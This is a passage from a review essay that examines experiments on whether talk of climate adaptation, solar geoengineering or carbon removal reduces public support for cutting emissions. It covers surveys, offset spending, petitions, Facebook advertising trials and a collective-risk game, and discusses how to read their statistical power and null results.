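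Greenhill and colleagues conclude that campaigners need not avoid talking about the cost of adaptation. That seems right for messages about cost, but the article people read described a bigger electricity bill, which doesn't protect them from climate change. Its message was in effect that they would pay for climate change one way or another, which is an argument for the petrol tax. A government announcement of a new flood barrier is much more comforting because it offers people protection.

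The choice of control group matters here too, because every participant read about some bad consequence of inaction. The experiment compared a large, vague danger with a smaller, more definite one, and had no group that read about neither.

### Damage close to home

Campaigners often stress local damage because they think people care more about a flood in their own town than about a melting glacier. Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel (2024), in *Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation*, argue that this emphasis can backfire. In November 2023 they asked 2,182 people in Germany to each divide €10 between projects that cut emissions and projects that help Germany adapt. The researchers paid out one in ten of these decisions with real money.

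Before deciding, most participants read a forecast of heatwaves, floods and droughts. The forecasts covered either Germany in the current decade or the whole world up to 2100. Each came in a mild version, with words like "slight", and a severe version, with words like "drastic".

| Forecast | Average amount for emissions cuts, out of €10 |
|---|---|
| Germany, this decade, mild | €5.77 |
| Germany, this decade, severe | €5.33 |
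| World, to 2100, mild | €5.51 |
| World, to 2100, severe | €5.87 |
| No forecast | €5.30 |

Participants gave €0.43 less to emissions cuts after the severe German forecast than after the mild one, but €0.36 more after the severe global forecast than after its mild version. Heckenhahn and colleagues think people match the remedy to the danger they have in mind. On this account, people thinking of damage at home in the next few years prefer flood defences and heatwave plans, which work quickly and locally, while those thinking of damage across the world by 2100 prefer emissions cuts, which work slowly and everywhere.

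This account is plausible, but the bottom row complicates the warning to campaigners. People who read no forecast gave €5.30 to emissions cuts, almost exactly what people gave after reading the severe German forecast. Compared with no forecast, the severe one made almost no difference, while the mild German forecast shifted money towards emissions cuts. Perhaps people who learned that Germany would suffer little damage saw less need for German flood defences. The group with no forecast had only 188 members and differed somewhat from the others in age and sex, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that the measured harm from talking about local damage depends heavily on the comparison group.

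Participants also couldn't keep any of the money or add to it, so every euro for adaptation was a euro less for emissions cuts. If the severe German forecast made someone keener on both, but especially on adaptation, they would give less to emissions cuts, which would look like crowding out. The experiment therefore shows how people divide a fixed budget, but not whether they would support a larger one.

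Local climate information sometimes raises support for emissions cuts when researchers measure that support on its own. Binelli and Loveless (2025), in *Environmental actions, support for policy, and information's provision*, surveyed 2,621 American adults and showed some of them an interactive map of the future climate of their own city. A person from Indianapolis, for example, learned that in 60 years the city would feel like Jonesboro, Arkansas, which is about 11°F warmer. The map increased support among both Democrats and Republicans for a set of climate policies that included higher taxes on fossil fuels. It worked better than a map of past changes in the local climate.

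In New Zealand, Victoria University of Wellington's *Perceptions of sea-level rise in Wellington City and Kapiti Coast districts* (2012) reports that information about rising seas generally made residents more concerned and more supportive of action, though the effects were usually small.

In other experiments, telling people about local climate damage has had little effect. Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Climate Change*, surveyed more than 40,000 people in twenty countries and showed some of them a video about the effects of climate change in their own country. That video did not increase support for climate policies, but videos explaining how the policies work and who gains from them did. An experiment in Vermont, described in Climate Outreach's *Is local always better*, suggested that news of local impacts may not be enough to make people act and could discourage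 some of them.

These findings are compatible because news of local damage can raise support for adaptation more than support for emissions cuts, which may rise a little or stay the same. Only the German experiment would measure that as a loss for emissions cuts.

### What conservative support for adaptation means

Conservatives tend to prefer adaptation to emissions cuts. *Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation* (Bayes, Molden and Druckman, 2026) reports two experiments in the United States, the first with Republicans only and the second with Democrats as well. Republicans supported adaptation more than emissions cuts in their general beliefs and in the policies they favoured, but not in what they expected to do themselves. Democrats preferred emissions cuts.

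In the first experiment, reported in the working paper *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation* (2025), 1,516 Republicans answered questions about adapting to extreme weather. Some of them read versions that attributed the weather to human-induced climate change. Republicans were more favourable to adaptation when the questions left this out, but the wording made no such difference to Democrats. Ray (2023) found something similar in an American survey from 2014, in which calling an environmental policy a response to climate change reduced support for it, depending on people's party.

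Bayes and colleagues point out that preparing for a storm fits conservative ideas about self-reliance and security, while emissions cuts usually mean regulation. A similar pattern appeared in Heckenhahn's experiment in Germany. Green voters gave 65% of their money to emissions cuts, while voters for the far-right AfD gave 46% and were the only party's voters to favour adaptation.

None of this shows whether adaptation takes support away from emissions cuts. A Republican's support for a sea wall replaces support for a carbon tax only if that person would otherwise have backed the tax; if not, it is additional. Bayes and colleagues always asked about adaptation before emissions cuts, so they had no comparison group of Republicans who were asked about emissions cuts without first considering adaptation.

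The other evidence suggests that ordinary voters mostly support adaptation in addition to emissions cuts, not instead of them. In surveys of 616 and 309 people in the UK and Switzerland, *Hand in hand* (2015) reports that people who were willing to cut emissions also tended to be willing to prepare for the effects of climate change. General concern about the climate could raise support for both, so this correlation doesn't rule out the possibility that support for adaptation displaces some support for emissions cuts. In Howell's experiment, the unworried readers, who are probably more conservative than average, supported emissions policies more after reading about adaptation than after reading about emissions cuts. Byfuglien and colleagues saw no change among farmers who had strongly opposed the emissions agreement from the start, but these farmers had little support to lose.

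In Howell's study, the readers who responded less well to adaptation than to emissions cuts were those already worried about climate change. If adaptation does reduce public support for emissions cuts, the loss may therefore come from this group. A campaign that wins over conservatives by talking about storm defences could in principle lose some support among people who are already worried, and an average across both groups might not show it.

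Politicians are a different case because they can offer adaptation instead of emissions cuts. Bayes and colleagues cite research showing that blog posts from conservative think tanks in the United States and Germany increasingly argue for putting adaptation first because it avoids the economic cost of cutting emissions. They also note that Ron DeSantis and Greg Abbott, the Republican governors of Florida and Texas, have funded large resilience projects without directly acknowledging a need to address climate change. Bayes and colleagues recognize that their own advice to talk about extreme weather could bring Republicans into a coalition for adaptation but leaves out climate change, the reason for cutting emissions.

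## Survey experiments on solar geoengineering and carbon removal

Geoengineering should be the climate remedy most likely to make people complacent, because it could look like a complete answer, as Lin feared. Researchers have tested this with the same kind of experiment they used for adaptation, but with a short text about solar geoengineering or carbon removal. A few experiments found signs of crowding out, but most found little change in either direction.

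### Signs of crowding out

In 2017 Victoria Campbell-Arvai and three colleagues published a survey of 984 American adults. Some participants read about carbon removal in general. Others read about a single method, which was direct air capture (machines filter carbon dioxide out of the air), bioenergy with carbon capture (power plants burn crops or wood and bury the carbon dioxide), or reforestation. A control group read about none of these.

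People who read about carbon removal in general, or about either of the industrial methods, saw climate change as less of a threat. People who saw less of a threat also tended to support policies for cutting emissions less. This pattern was strongest among conservatives, but moderates and liberals showed it too. Reading about reforestation did not make climate change seem less threatening, and it increased conservatives' support for the policies. EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, suggested that people may have expected trees to remove too little carbon to make much difference, or seen planting them as more natural.

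Campbell-Arvai and colleagues reported an *indirect* effect, which is less direct evidence than EPIC implied when it presented the study as proof that knowing about carbon removal can weaken support for emissions cuts. Researchers calculate an indirect effect by multiplying two numbers: how much the text changes perceived threat, and how strongly perceived threat is associated with policy support. Suppose, using invented figures, that a text lowers perceived threat by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average). If support falls by half a standard deviation for each standard deviation drop in threat, the indirect effect is −0.1. But the same text might also raise support by 0.1 in another way, perhaps by reminding people how serious the problem is, leaving overall support unchanged. In the 2017 study, such positive effects partly offset the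 indirect effect in some cases.

The link between threat and support is also only a correlation, because the researchers could randomly assign which text people read but not how threatened they felt. A person's politics could easily influence both their sense of threat and their support.

The same four researchers tested carbon removal again in *Moral hazard or not?* (Hart, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues, 2022), and most of their results could not be distinguished from no effect. In the first of two experiments, they put a message about carbon removal into a national survey. In the second, they used four groups to separate the effect of reading about carbon removal from the effect of reading about heatwaves, floods and rising seas. They found a hint of a very small risk compensation effect in the first experiment, but whether it appeared depended on whether they adjusted for political ideology.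 Random assignment should make the groups politically similar anyway, so an effect that depends on this adjustment is probably too small for the experiment to measure well.

Hart and colleagues found no risk salience effect from carbon removal either, although reading about climate damage made people feel more threatened. Hart said in CLOSUP's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022) that moral hazard effects "are likely to be very small" even when they occur.

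The clearest evidence of crowding out comes from an American experiment that Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues published in 2019. Participants who read a description of geoengineering as a major solution worried less about climate change and gave less support to emissions cuts. Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) write in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions* that this description suggested "we wouldn't have to do much more". Describing geoengineering as a partial solution did not reduce worry or support for emissions cuts.

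This is believable partly because it is unsurprising. People who read and believe that little more needs doing have a good reason to want less done. In the earlier worked example, the text would have raised *s′*, the share of the damage that people think the remedy prevents. The resulting fall in support is a mistake because the claim is false, but the readers are reasoning sensibly from what they read.

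Raimi found that describing geoengineering as disastrous also lowered support for emissions cuts, apparently because people saw the technology as riskier. This is more puzzling than Raimi's other result, because if people back emissions cuts to avoid a frightening technology, the description should have raised support. Perhaps it made some of them feel that the situation was hopeless.

*Fast, cheap, and imperfect?* (Mahajan, Tingley and Wagner, 2018) cites another finding on this side. In a 2017 study by Sütterlin and Siegrist, merely introducing solar geoengineering made people less willing to consider other climate technologies.

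### Descriptions that include the risks

Other researchers have given people brief or balanced accounts of solar geoengineering and found no loss of support for climate policy. In *Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science*, Fairbrother (2016) gave some members of a nationally representative British sample a short introduction to the subject. The introduction had no effect on most people's willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy or on their trust in climate science. Trust did rise among conservatives who had first answered the question about taxes. Fairbrother took this as partial support for the theory that conservatives distrust climate science because they dislike the regulation it seems to call for.

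In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,571 American adults in June 2020. About half first read an illustrated summary of solar geoengineering. Everyone then said how they would vote in an imaginary national referendum on a carbon tax that would start at $15 per ton of carbon dioxide and cost the average person about $10 a month. The money would go to clean energy, clean air and water, and local communities. The researchers asked about a specific tax because people tend to like climate policy more in general than in detail.

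Cherry and colleagues also asked about people's general outlook, using two scales. The first measured approval of social hierarchy, from "egalitarians" (low) to "hierarchists" (high). The second measured how far respondents thought people should look after themselves, from "communitarians" (low) to "individualists" (high).

| | Support for the tax, no information | Support after reading about solar geoengineering |
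|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 65.5% | 68.7% |
| Egalitarians | 79.8% | 86.1% |
| Hierarchists | 45.6% | 45.7% |
| Communitarians | 79.4% | 85.6% |
| Individualists | 47.0% | 46.7% |

Cherry and colleagues concluded that the information significantly increased support for the tax, but their result is weaker evidence of crowding in than that conclusion suggests. The overall difference was 3.2 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 17% of the time. The difference became statistically significant, at 3.5 points, only after the researchers adjusted for people's characteristics and opinions. People gave some of those opinions, such as how well they thought the tax would work, after reading the text. Antoan and colleagues point out that adjusting for such answers can bias a randomised comparison, because the text may have changed them too. The experiment is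 still evidence against a large crowding-out effect.

Antoan and colleagues avoided this problem by asking their background questions first. They also preregistered the study, recording their planned analysis in advance, which left them less freedom to pick a flattering one. In April 2024 they surveyed 2,509 US residents, who all first read how carbon emissions warm the planet. A quarter read nothing more, and another quarter also read that cutting emissions is essential. Of the rest, some read a balanced account of putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, and the others read both messages. The researchers then averaged each person's support for eight policies, including a carbon tax, stricter fuel efficiency standards and more nuclear power.

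People clearly took in the account of solar geoengineering. About 70% of those who had read it later recognised that some experts regard releasing sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere as promising, compared with about 20% of the others. Yet their support for emissions cuts hardly changed. Support was an estimated 0.053 standard deviations higher among people who read both messages than among those who read neither. All the estimates were positive, but none was statistically significant.

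Some other attitudes did change. People who read about solar geoengineering had less faith that technology could solve the problem without large emissions cuts (by 0.144 standard deviations). They were also more likely to agree that failing to cut emissions now would probably mean using "unproven technologies with harmful consequences" later (by 0.195 standard deviations). Antoan and colleagues see this as evidence that solar geoengineering can act as a "clarion call", another name for risk salience. But the text described an untested technology and its risks, so to some extent people were repeating what they had just read.

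Whatever caused these changes, they did not measurably affect policy support. This is a reason for caution about the 2017 carbon removal study, whose case for crowding out also depended on a change in how people saw the danger.

### Why the results differ

Overselling explains part of the difference. Raimi's experiment is the best evidence for this because it randomly assigned optimistic and moderate descriptions to similar people. *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner's Facebook experiment, likewise reports effects only from extreme messages and messengers.

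Overselling geoengineering doesn't always reduce concern about climate change. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group at Yale, ran an experiment in the United States and the UK in which some people read about geoengineering before assessing a scientific study of climate change. The group found no support for the moral hazard hypothesis. People who had read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned about climate change, and people with different cultural outlooks disagreed less about the science. The text they read was hardly balanced, though. Skeptical Science, a website about climate science, complained that it presented geoengineering as a way to spare consumers the costs and regulations of cutting emissions. The experiment also measured concern about climate change, and a person can become more concerned while coming to prefer solar geoengineering to a carbon tax.

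Corner and Pidgeon (2014), in *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument*, showed some of their 610 British participants an even more tempting message. A fictional scientist, Professor North, said that with geoengineering "we could carry on driving our cars and flying our planes". People who read this were no more likely than those who read a neutral statement to say that geoengineering made them less inclined to change their own behaviour. But every version of the text also warned that geoengineering probably had serious risks, which gave readers a reason to doubt the promise of an easy fix. Such a promise may reduce support only if readers believe it.

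The type of remedy might matter too. Carbon removal should be more reassuring than solar geoengineering, because it appears to undo the damage, whereas spraying particles into the stratosphere sounds alarming. The 2017 study of carbon removal and Cherry's study of solar geoengineering fit this idea, but Hart's mostly null results for carbon removal suggest a much smaller difference than those two studies do. The studies also used different texts, questions and samples, any of which could contribute to a gap between their results.

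Distrust may be one reason balanced descriptions do not make people complacent. *Public Perceptions of Geoengineering* (Raimi, 2021), a review of the research, reports that many people resist these technologies when they first hear of them. Their reactions depend on how much they trust the people involved, on their political and social identities, and on whether they think humans should tamper with nature. Someone who doesn't trust whoever would run a solar geoengineering programme has little reason to feel protected by it.

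People who like a climate remedy may not see it as a replacement for emissions cuts. Sloot and Bostrom (2024) surveyed 2,891 Americans for *The role of framing in public support for direct air capture*. They told some that direct air capture was essential whatever happened to emissions, and others that the need for it would depend on how far emissions fell. They also varied whether the technology would remove past or future emissions. The wording had only weak effects on support. People who worried more about climate change supported direct air capture more, but they were also more likely to expect it to prolong the use of fossil fuels.

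Studies conflict on which people are most likely to change their minds about emissions cuts. In the 2017 study, carbon removal reassured conservatives most. Cherry and colleagues report that conservatives and moderates were less affected than liberals in Raimi's 2019 experiment. They themselves found increased support only among egalitarians and communitarians, who tend to be on the left. Antoan and colleagues found almost the reverse. Support rose by about 0.12 standard deviations among people who initially had little or no concern about climate change, and it may have fallen slightly among liberals.

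The result for unconcerned people resembles Howell's adaptation experiment, where less worried readers responded better to adaptation. People who already strongly support emissions cuts may have little room to support them more. But the difference between unconcerned people and everyone else in Antoan's study narrowly missed statistical significance. With so many contradictory patterns, none is a safe basis for predicting who will become complacent.

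### Unfamiliar subjects and agreeable answers

Most people in these surveys had barely heard of the technologies. In Mahajan and colleagues' 2016 poll of 1,000 Americans, 57% were not at all familiar with solar geoengineering. Only 2% of Corner and Pidgeon's participants said they knew a fair amount or more about geoengineering. *Public engagement with emerging technologies* raises the concern that people cannot give meaningful opinions on such subjects without thinking them through first. Many respondents may form an opinion on the spot because a survey asks for one.

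People tend to agree with survey statements, especially when they have no settled view. This is a serious problem when researchers ask people directly whether geoengineering will make society complacent. Mahajan and colleagues tested this by asking a random half of their sample whether knowing about solar geoengineering would motivate society to cut emissions *less*, and the other half whether it would motivate society to cut them *more*. Both halves tended to agree. Most earlier surveys had included only the "less" question, so they probably exaggerated how many people expect moral hazard.

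The same tendency may have affected Corner and Pidgeon's results. They found that people who valued wealth, power and personal success were more likely to say that geoengineering made them less inclined to change their own behaviour, which suggests complacency. These people were also more likely to say that it made the risks of climate change seem worse than they had thought, which suggests alarm. A person could sincerely hold both views, but someone who agrees with most statements would also be likely to agree with both.

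Corner and Pidgeon found that climate sceptics were more likely to say that geoengineering made them less inclined to change their behaviour. This is weak evidence that geoengineering would reduce people's efforts, because many sceptics had probably not planned to change much. Members of environmental groups were more likely to expect other people and politicians to become complacent. The survey did not measure whether anyone became complacent or changed their behaviour less.

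Randomised experiments largely avoid the bias from respondents' tendency to agree with survey statements. If both groups answer the same questions about a carbon tax, this tendency should raise support in both by about the same amount, so the difference between them still reflects what they read. However, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) point out in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* that if the control group reads nothing about climate change, any effect might come from being reminded of climate change rather than from reading about geoengineering.

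Nearly all the experiments also involve a single, brief exposure. Cherry's whole survey took less than five minutes. If governments seriously considered solar geoengineering, people would hear about it for years, often from companies and politicians with an interest in slowing emissions cuts. Bodansky and Parker, who believe the evidence mostly counts against moral hazard, acknowledge in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* (2021) that "familiarity might breed indifference". The technology might alarm people at first but reassure them once they are used to it.

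*Learning increases both acceptability and scrutiny of carbon dioxide removal methods* (Dörpmund, Reiner and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to look at longer exposure. It surveyed students in a six-week online course on carbon removal and found that they became both more accepting of the methods and more critical of them. But the students were already interested in climate solutions, and few completed both surveys. The first survey had 366 respondents and the last had 83, and the researchers could match the two sets of answers for only 29 people. The study therefore can't tell us how the general public would respond to years of debate.

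### How to read a null result

A null result can occur even when there is an effect, if the effect is too small for the study to distinguish from chance. We therefore need to know how small an effect the study could have detected.

Suppose researchers give a text to *n* people and compare their answers with those of *n* others who did not read it. Even if the text does nothing, the two averages will differ a little by chance. The typical size of this error, in standard deviations, is √(2/*n*). By the usual convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times this error. But if the true effect is exactly that large, the study will find it only about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it. To have an 80% chance of finding the effect, called 80% power, the true effect must be larger by another 0.84 times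 the error. Adding 1.96 and 0.84 gives

smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8√(2/*n*).

With 1,150 people in each group, this comes to about 0.12 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question where opinion is evenly split, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so 0.12 is about 6 points. The table applies the formula to several group sizes, assuming that the researchers divided people evenly:

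| People per group | Smallest detectable effect (standard deviations) | Equivalent on an evenly split yes-or-no question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.28 | 14 points | The 2017 carbon removal study; Corner and Pidgeon |
| 785 | 0.14 | 7 points | Cherry and colleagues |
| 1,255 | 0.11 | 5.6 points | Antoan and colleagues: everyone who read about solar geoengineering against everyone who didn't |
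| 9,800 | 0.04 | 2 points | None of these survey experiments |

If the true effect is half of a study's smallest detectable effect, the study has only about a 29% chance of finding it. So Corner and Pidgeon could easily have missed a change of 5 or 10 points caused by Professor North's promise. Small studies also exaggerate the effects they do find. With 200 people per group, the simple measured difference between two groups must be at least 0.2 standard deviations to count as significant, even if the true effect is only 0.05.

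Researchers can detect smaller effects than the formula suggests if they know people's views beforehand. Much of the variation in support for climate policy comes from how concerned people already are, and adjusting for earlier answers removes this variation. Antoan and colleagues made this adjustment and, judging from their published figures, could detect a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations between any two of their four groups, compared with 0.16 under the formula alone.

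The most useful figure is the range of true effects that would fit the results. For Cherry's unadjusted comparison, the usual 95% range runs from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 8. For people who read both of Antoan's messages, it runs from a fall of 0.01 standard deviations to a rise of 0.12. For everyone in that study who read about solar geoengineering, a fall of more than about 0.05 standard deviations, equivalent to 2.5 points on an evenly split question, would be hard to reconcile with the data.

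The closer a vote is, the smaller the effect that would matter politically. A loss of 5 percentage points, or about 0.1 standard deviations, would turn a 52% majority for a carbon tax into a 47% minority, so it seems a reasonable threshold for concern. Cherry's and Antoan's results make a loss that large unlikely after one balanced description. They cannot exclude a loss of about one point, which would matter in a very close vote, or a larger loss built up over years.

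Other influences on support are much larger. In Cherry's survey, egalitarians were 37 points more likely than hierarchists to support the tax. In Fairbrother's later experiments, reported in *When will people pay to pollute?* (2019), Britons became much more willing to pay environmental taxes if the government promised to cut other taxes in return, although distrust of politicians appeared to undo much of the gain. If talk of geoengineering reduced support for a tax by a point or two, a government could probably win back more by designing the tax well.

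Public support may not decide climate policy. Antoan and colleagues concluded that fears of moral hazard should not discourage research on solar geoengineering, as long as the public hears realistic messages about it. Olaf Corry, a scholar of international politics, called this "a huge leap". He pointed out that most Americans already tell pollsters they want faster emissions cuts, without getting them, and that elites would probably have more say than the public over solar geoengineering. Gernot Wagner, whose own research found little sign of moral hazard, agrees that such studies have limits. He said in Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024) that public opinion often "matters a lot less than what vested interests want".

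## Experiments that measured behaviour: money, petitions, Facebook and group games

People can tell a survey that they support a carbon tax without giving anything up. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo asked 2,284 Americans about such a tax and gave them the chance to donate to a climate charity and open a climate petition. Their answers were only weakly related to their actions. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, support for the tax had a correlation of 0.23 with donating and 0.15 with opening the petition. News of solar geoengineering could therefore change what people do without changing the opinions they state. A few researchers have looked for such changes by measuring what people do with small sums of money, what they click on, or how they play a game for cash.

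### Spending on carbon offsets

Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave 658 Germans €10 each. People could keep the money or spend some of it on carbon offsets, which are payments to projects that reduce emissions elsewhere. Each euro offset 50 kg of carbon dioxide. Everyone first read about climate change. One group then read about putting particles into the stratosphere, including the risks, while another read more about climate change so that the texts were equally long.

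| What people read | Number of people | Average spent on offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change only | 243 | €4.00 |
| Climate change and solar geoengineering | 211 | €4.59 |
| Climate change at greater length | 204 | €4.22 |

The differences between these averages were not statistically significant. Reading about solar geoengineering had a significant effect, of about 77 cents, only after the researchers adjusted for people's characteristics and opinions, including how morally obliged they felt to help and how well they thought offsets worked. But people gave these opinions after reading the texts, which is the same weakness as in Cherry's carbon tax survey.

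The researchers also excluded nearly half of the 1,262 people who finished, 375 because they had gone too fast to have read the material and 210 because they had answered "don't know" to an important question. Both grounds were reasonable, but excluding people after they have read different texts can make the groups less comparable.

Based on the published averages, the true effect on spending of the solar geoengineering text, compared with the short climate text, is probably between a fall of about €0.15 and a rise of about €1.30. This is good evidence against a large drop and weak evidence for an increase.

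Merk and colleagues think spending on offsets rose because people saw solar geoengineering as a threat and wanted to make its use less likely. People who objected even to laboratory research on it bought more offsets, but so did people who had no objection. Alarm about climate change doesn't explain the increase either. After reading about solar geoengineering, 42% said they were more alarmed and 3% said they were less alarmed, but those whose alarm had not changed also bought more.

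People who thought the technology would work had the best reason to relax, yet they spent about as much on offsets as people who had not read about it. This counts against risk compensation, though they were only a fraction of the 211 people in the experiment. Buying an offset with a researcher's money is also much easier than flying less or paying a higher fuel bill every year.

### Donations and petitions

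People who guess what an experiment is about may behave as they think the researchers want, so Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo hid their subject among other topics. Each participant read three short texts, two of them about abortion and gene editing. The third was about solar geoengineering for some people, about climate change and emissions cuts for others, and about racism for the rest.

Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions on the texts. They could keep this money or give it to one of three funds, for climate change, global poverty or the long-term future. They also saw links to three real petitions, one about climate change. For the opinion questions, the researchers paid a bonus to people whose answers were more common than participants had predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy.

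| | Racism text | Emissions cuts text | Solar geoengineering text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated to the climate fund | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Opened the climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 |

None of the differences between the solar geoengineering group and the racism group was statistically significant. The researchers also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out effects above a chosen size. These ruled out a change of more than 5 percentage points in the share who donated, 6 percentage points in the share who opened the petition, and about 0.2 points on either opinion scale.

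Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo regard any effect smaller than 5 percentage points as negligible. That threshold is generous, because only about 15% of people donated, so a 5-point fall would mean the climate fund lost a third of its donors. Judging from the published margins of error, the data are compatible with a fall of about 3 points in donors or 4 points in petition clicks, which would be nearly a fifth of the donors or a quarter of the clicks.

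One difference was significant, though the researchers had not planned to test it. People who read about solar geoengineering were less inclined to cut their own emissions than people who read about emissions cuts. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo don't count this as moral hazard, because people who read nothing about climate change were no more inclined to cut their emissions than those who read about solar geoengineering. It seems that the text on emissions cuts encouraged its readers and the solar geoengineering text had no effect.

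That is a fair answer to the fear of complacency, but the result may still matter because media attention is limited. If a newspaper runs its only climate article on solar geoengineering, readers miss any encouragement an article on emissions cuts would have given them. But this encouragement didn't show up in donations or petition clicks.

The sample was better educated than the American population, and 57% of participants were liberal. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also acknowledge that hiding the purpose so carefully may have made the text too subtle to have much effect.

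### Facebook advertisements

Merk and Wagner tested many more people, none of whom knew they were in an experiment. In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, they report three Facebook advertising campaigns for a large American environmental charity. The campaigns reached about 340,000 users in total, and each user saw only one version of an advertisement.

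The first campaign ran for four days in June 2018. It reached 171,607 users, and 1.88% of them "liked" the charity's page. The advertisements came in pairs that differed mainly in whether they mentioned solar geoengineering. One pair invited people to promote "rational" climate policy and another "sensible" policy. A third presented technology as a quick fix. The fourth attacked the oil industry, and the version that mentioned solar geoengineering called it "Big Oil's latest excuse".

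Mentioning solar geoengineering in an advertisement made no significant difference in any of the four target audiences. Differences between users mattered more. In the largest audience, about 2.4% of users interested in environmental topics liked the page, compared with 1.1% of the others.

The attack on the oil industry was the exception. Among users interested in the environment, adding solar geoengineering to the attack raised likes from conservatives by 0.61 percentage points and lowered likes from liberals by 0.74 points. This is probably weak evidence about views of solar geoengineering, because liberals had especially liked the plain attack on oil companies, conservatives had not, and the extra subject made the attack less direct.

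The other two campaigns ran in 2019 and used the same five messages. One message called for emissions cuts. Two said that carbon removal or solar geoengineering leaves the root cause untouched, and asked people not to be "distracted" by it and to support emissions cuts. The last two said the technology helps "without needing to cut" emissions, and asked for support in exploring it. One campaign invited about 91,000 users to sign up for the charity's newsletter, and the other invited about 82,000 to like its page.

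| Message | Newsletter: liberals | Newsletter: moderates | Newsletter: conservatives | Likes: liberals | Likes: moderates | Likes: conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions cuts only | 2.06% | 1.34% | 0.75% | 2.70% | 2.55% | 3.32% |
| Don't be distracted by carbon removal | 1.32% | 0.57% | 0.53% | 2.60% | 2.76% | 2.69% |
| Carbon removal instead of cuts | 1.17% | 0.64% | 0.53% | 2.13% | 2.22% | 2.43% |
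| Don't be distracted by solar geoengineering | 0.89% | 0.86% | 0.51% | 3.07% | 3.56% | 2.86% |
| Solar geoengineering instead of cuts | 1.25% | 0.90% | 0.65% | 2.74% | 2.40% | 2.80% |

The newsletter figures don't fit the paper's title well. Among liberals, signups were between 36% and 57% lower for the messages that mentioned either technology. Merk and Wagner describe this as crowding out. But they had reasoned that if people were complacent, the messages offering a technology instead of cuts would attract more signups than the others. By that reasoning, the low signups suggest that people were not complacent.

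A missing signup is hard to interpret, because a liberal who ignores an invitation to help explore solar geoengineering may dislike the technology, may have lost interest in climate change, or may not have understood the advertisement. The "don't be distracted" messages are a better test, because they asked people to support the same work as the plain message did. Signups fell for these too, but the messages were much longer and described something unfamiliar, which could put people off by itself. If readers had become complacent, likes should have fallen as well, but the same messages caused no clear fall in likes among liberals, and moderates were more likely to like the page after seeing the message about solar geoengineering.

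Liking a page takes a second, although friends can see it. Signing up for a newsletter takes more effort but is private and commits nobody to anything. Neither action shows whether a person would vote for a carbon tax. Both are also rare, and fewer than 900 of the newsletter campaign's 91,000 users signed up. Facebook's software also helps decide who sees an advertisement, so the people who saw one version may have differed from those who saw another in ways the researchers couldn't check.

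### How a collective-risk game works

People acted alone in all these experiments, but governments have to consider what other governments will do. Economists study that kind of problem with collective-risk games. *Climate Games* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2024) describes the basic version, called the disaster game. Each player in a group receives some money and decides how much to pay into a common fund. If the fund reaches a set threshold, there is no disaster and everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a simulated disaster will probably wipe out whatever the players kept. The group does best if it reaches the threshold, but each player would prefer the others to pay.

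Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023), in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, used a version in which the loss is certain but contributions reduce it gradually. There are four players, and in the simplest case each starts with 50 tokens, which the researchers later exchange for cash. Every token that a player contributes protects 1% of what each player has left, so 100 tokens protect everything. A player who gives *g* tokens, in a group that gives *G* altogether, finishes with

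(50 − *g*) × *G*/100.

If everyone gives 25, the group reaches 100 and each player finishes with 25 tokens. But if one player gives only 15 while the others give 25, that player finishes with 35 × 0.9 = 31.5 and the others get 22.5. Selfish players would keep cutting back until each gave 10. At that point nobody could gain by changing, and everyone would finish with 40 × 0.4 = 16.

The researchers then added a second stage to represent solar geoengineering. If the group misses the threshold, any one player can impose a free technology on all four. Everyone keeps their remaining tokens if it works and loses them all if it fails. Players know the chance of success before they contribute.

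A player who cares only about average winnings will deploy the technology whenever its chance of success is greater than the share of tokens already protected, which is 40% with selfish players. In theory, then, players will deploy a technology with a 50% or 90% chance of success, which makes contributions pointless, so they should fall to zero. With a 10% or 30% chance, nobody should deploy it and contributions should stay at 40. The theory therefore predicts that the technology can reduce cooperation or leave it unchanged, but never increase it.

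### When a dangerous technology raises cooperation

The 104 people who played this game behaved differently from the predictions in the table. Those predictions are for groups whose members start with the same amount of money, but the results also include groups where some players start with more than others.

| Chance that the technology works | Predicted group contribution | Average group contribution | Groups that reached 100 | Players who deployed it when the group fell short |
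|---|---|---|---|---|
| No technology | 40 | 77.9 | 8% | n/a |
| 90% | 0 | 65.4 | 8% | 80% |
| 50% | 0 | 93.2 | 36% | 15% |
| 30% | 40 | 92.3 | 33% | 3% |
| 10% | 40 | 95.0 | 39% | 7% |

When the technology had a 50% chance of success or less, groups with it contributed significantly more than groups without it, and reached the threshold about four or five times as often. In unequal groups, the extra contributions came mainly from the richer players. Cherry and colleagues suggest that people contributed more because they feared a "rogue" player would deploy the technology.

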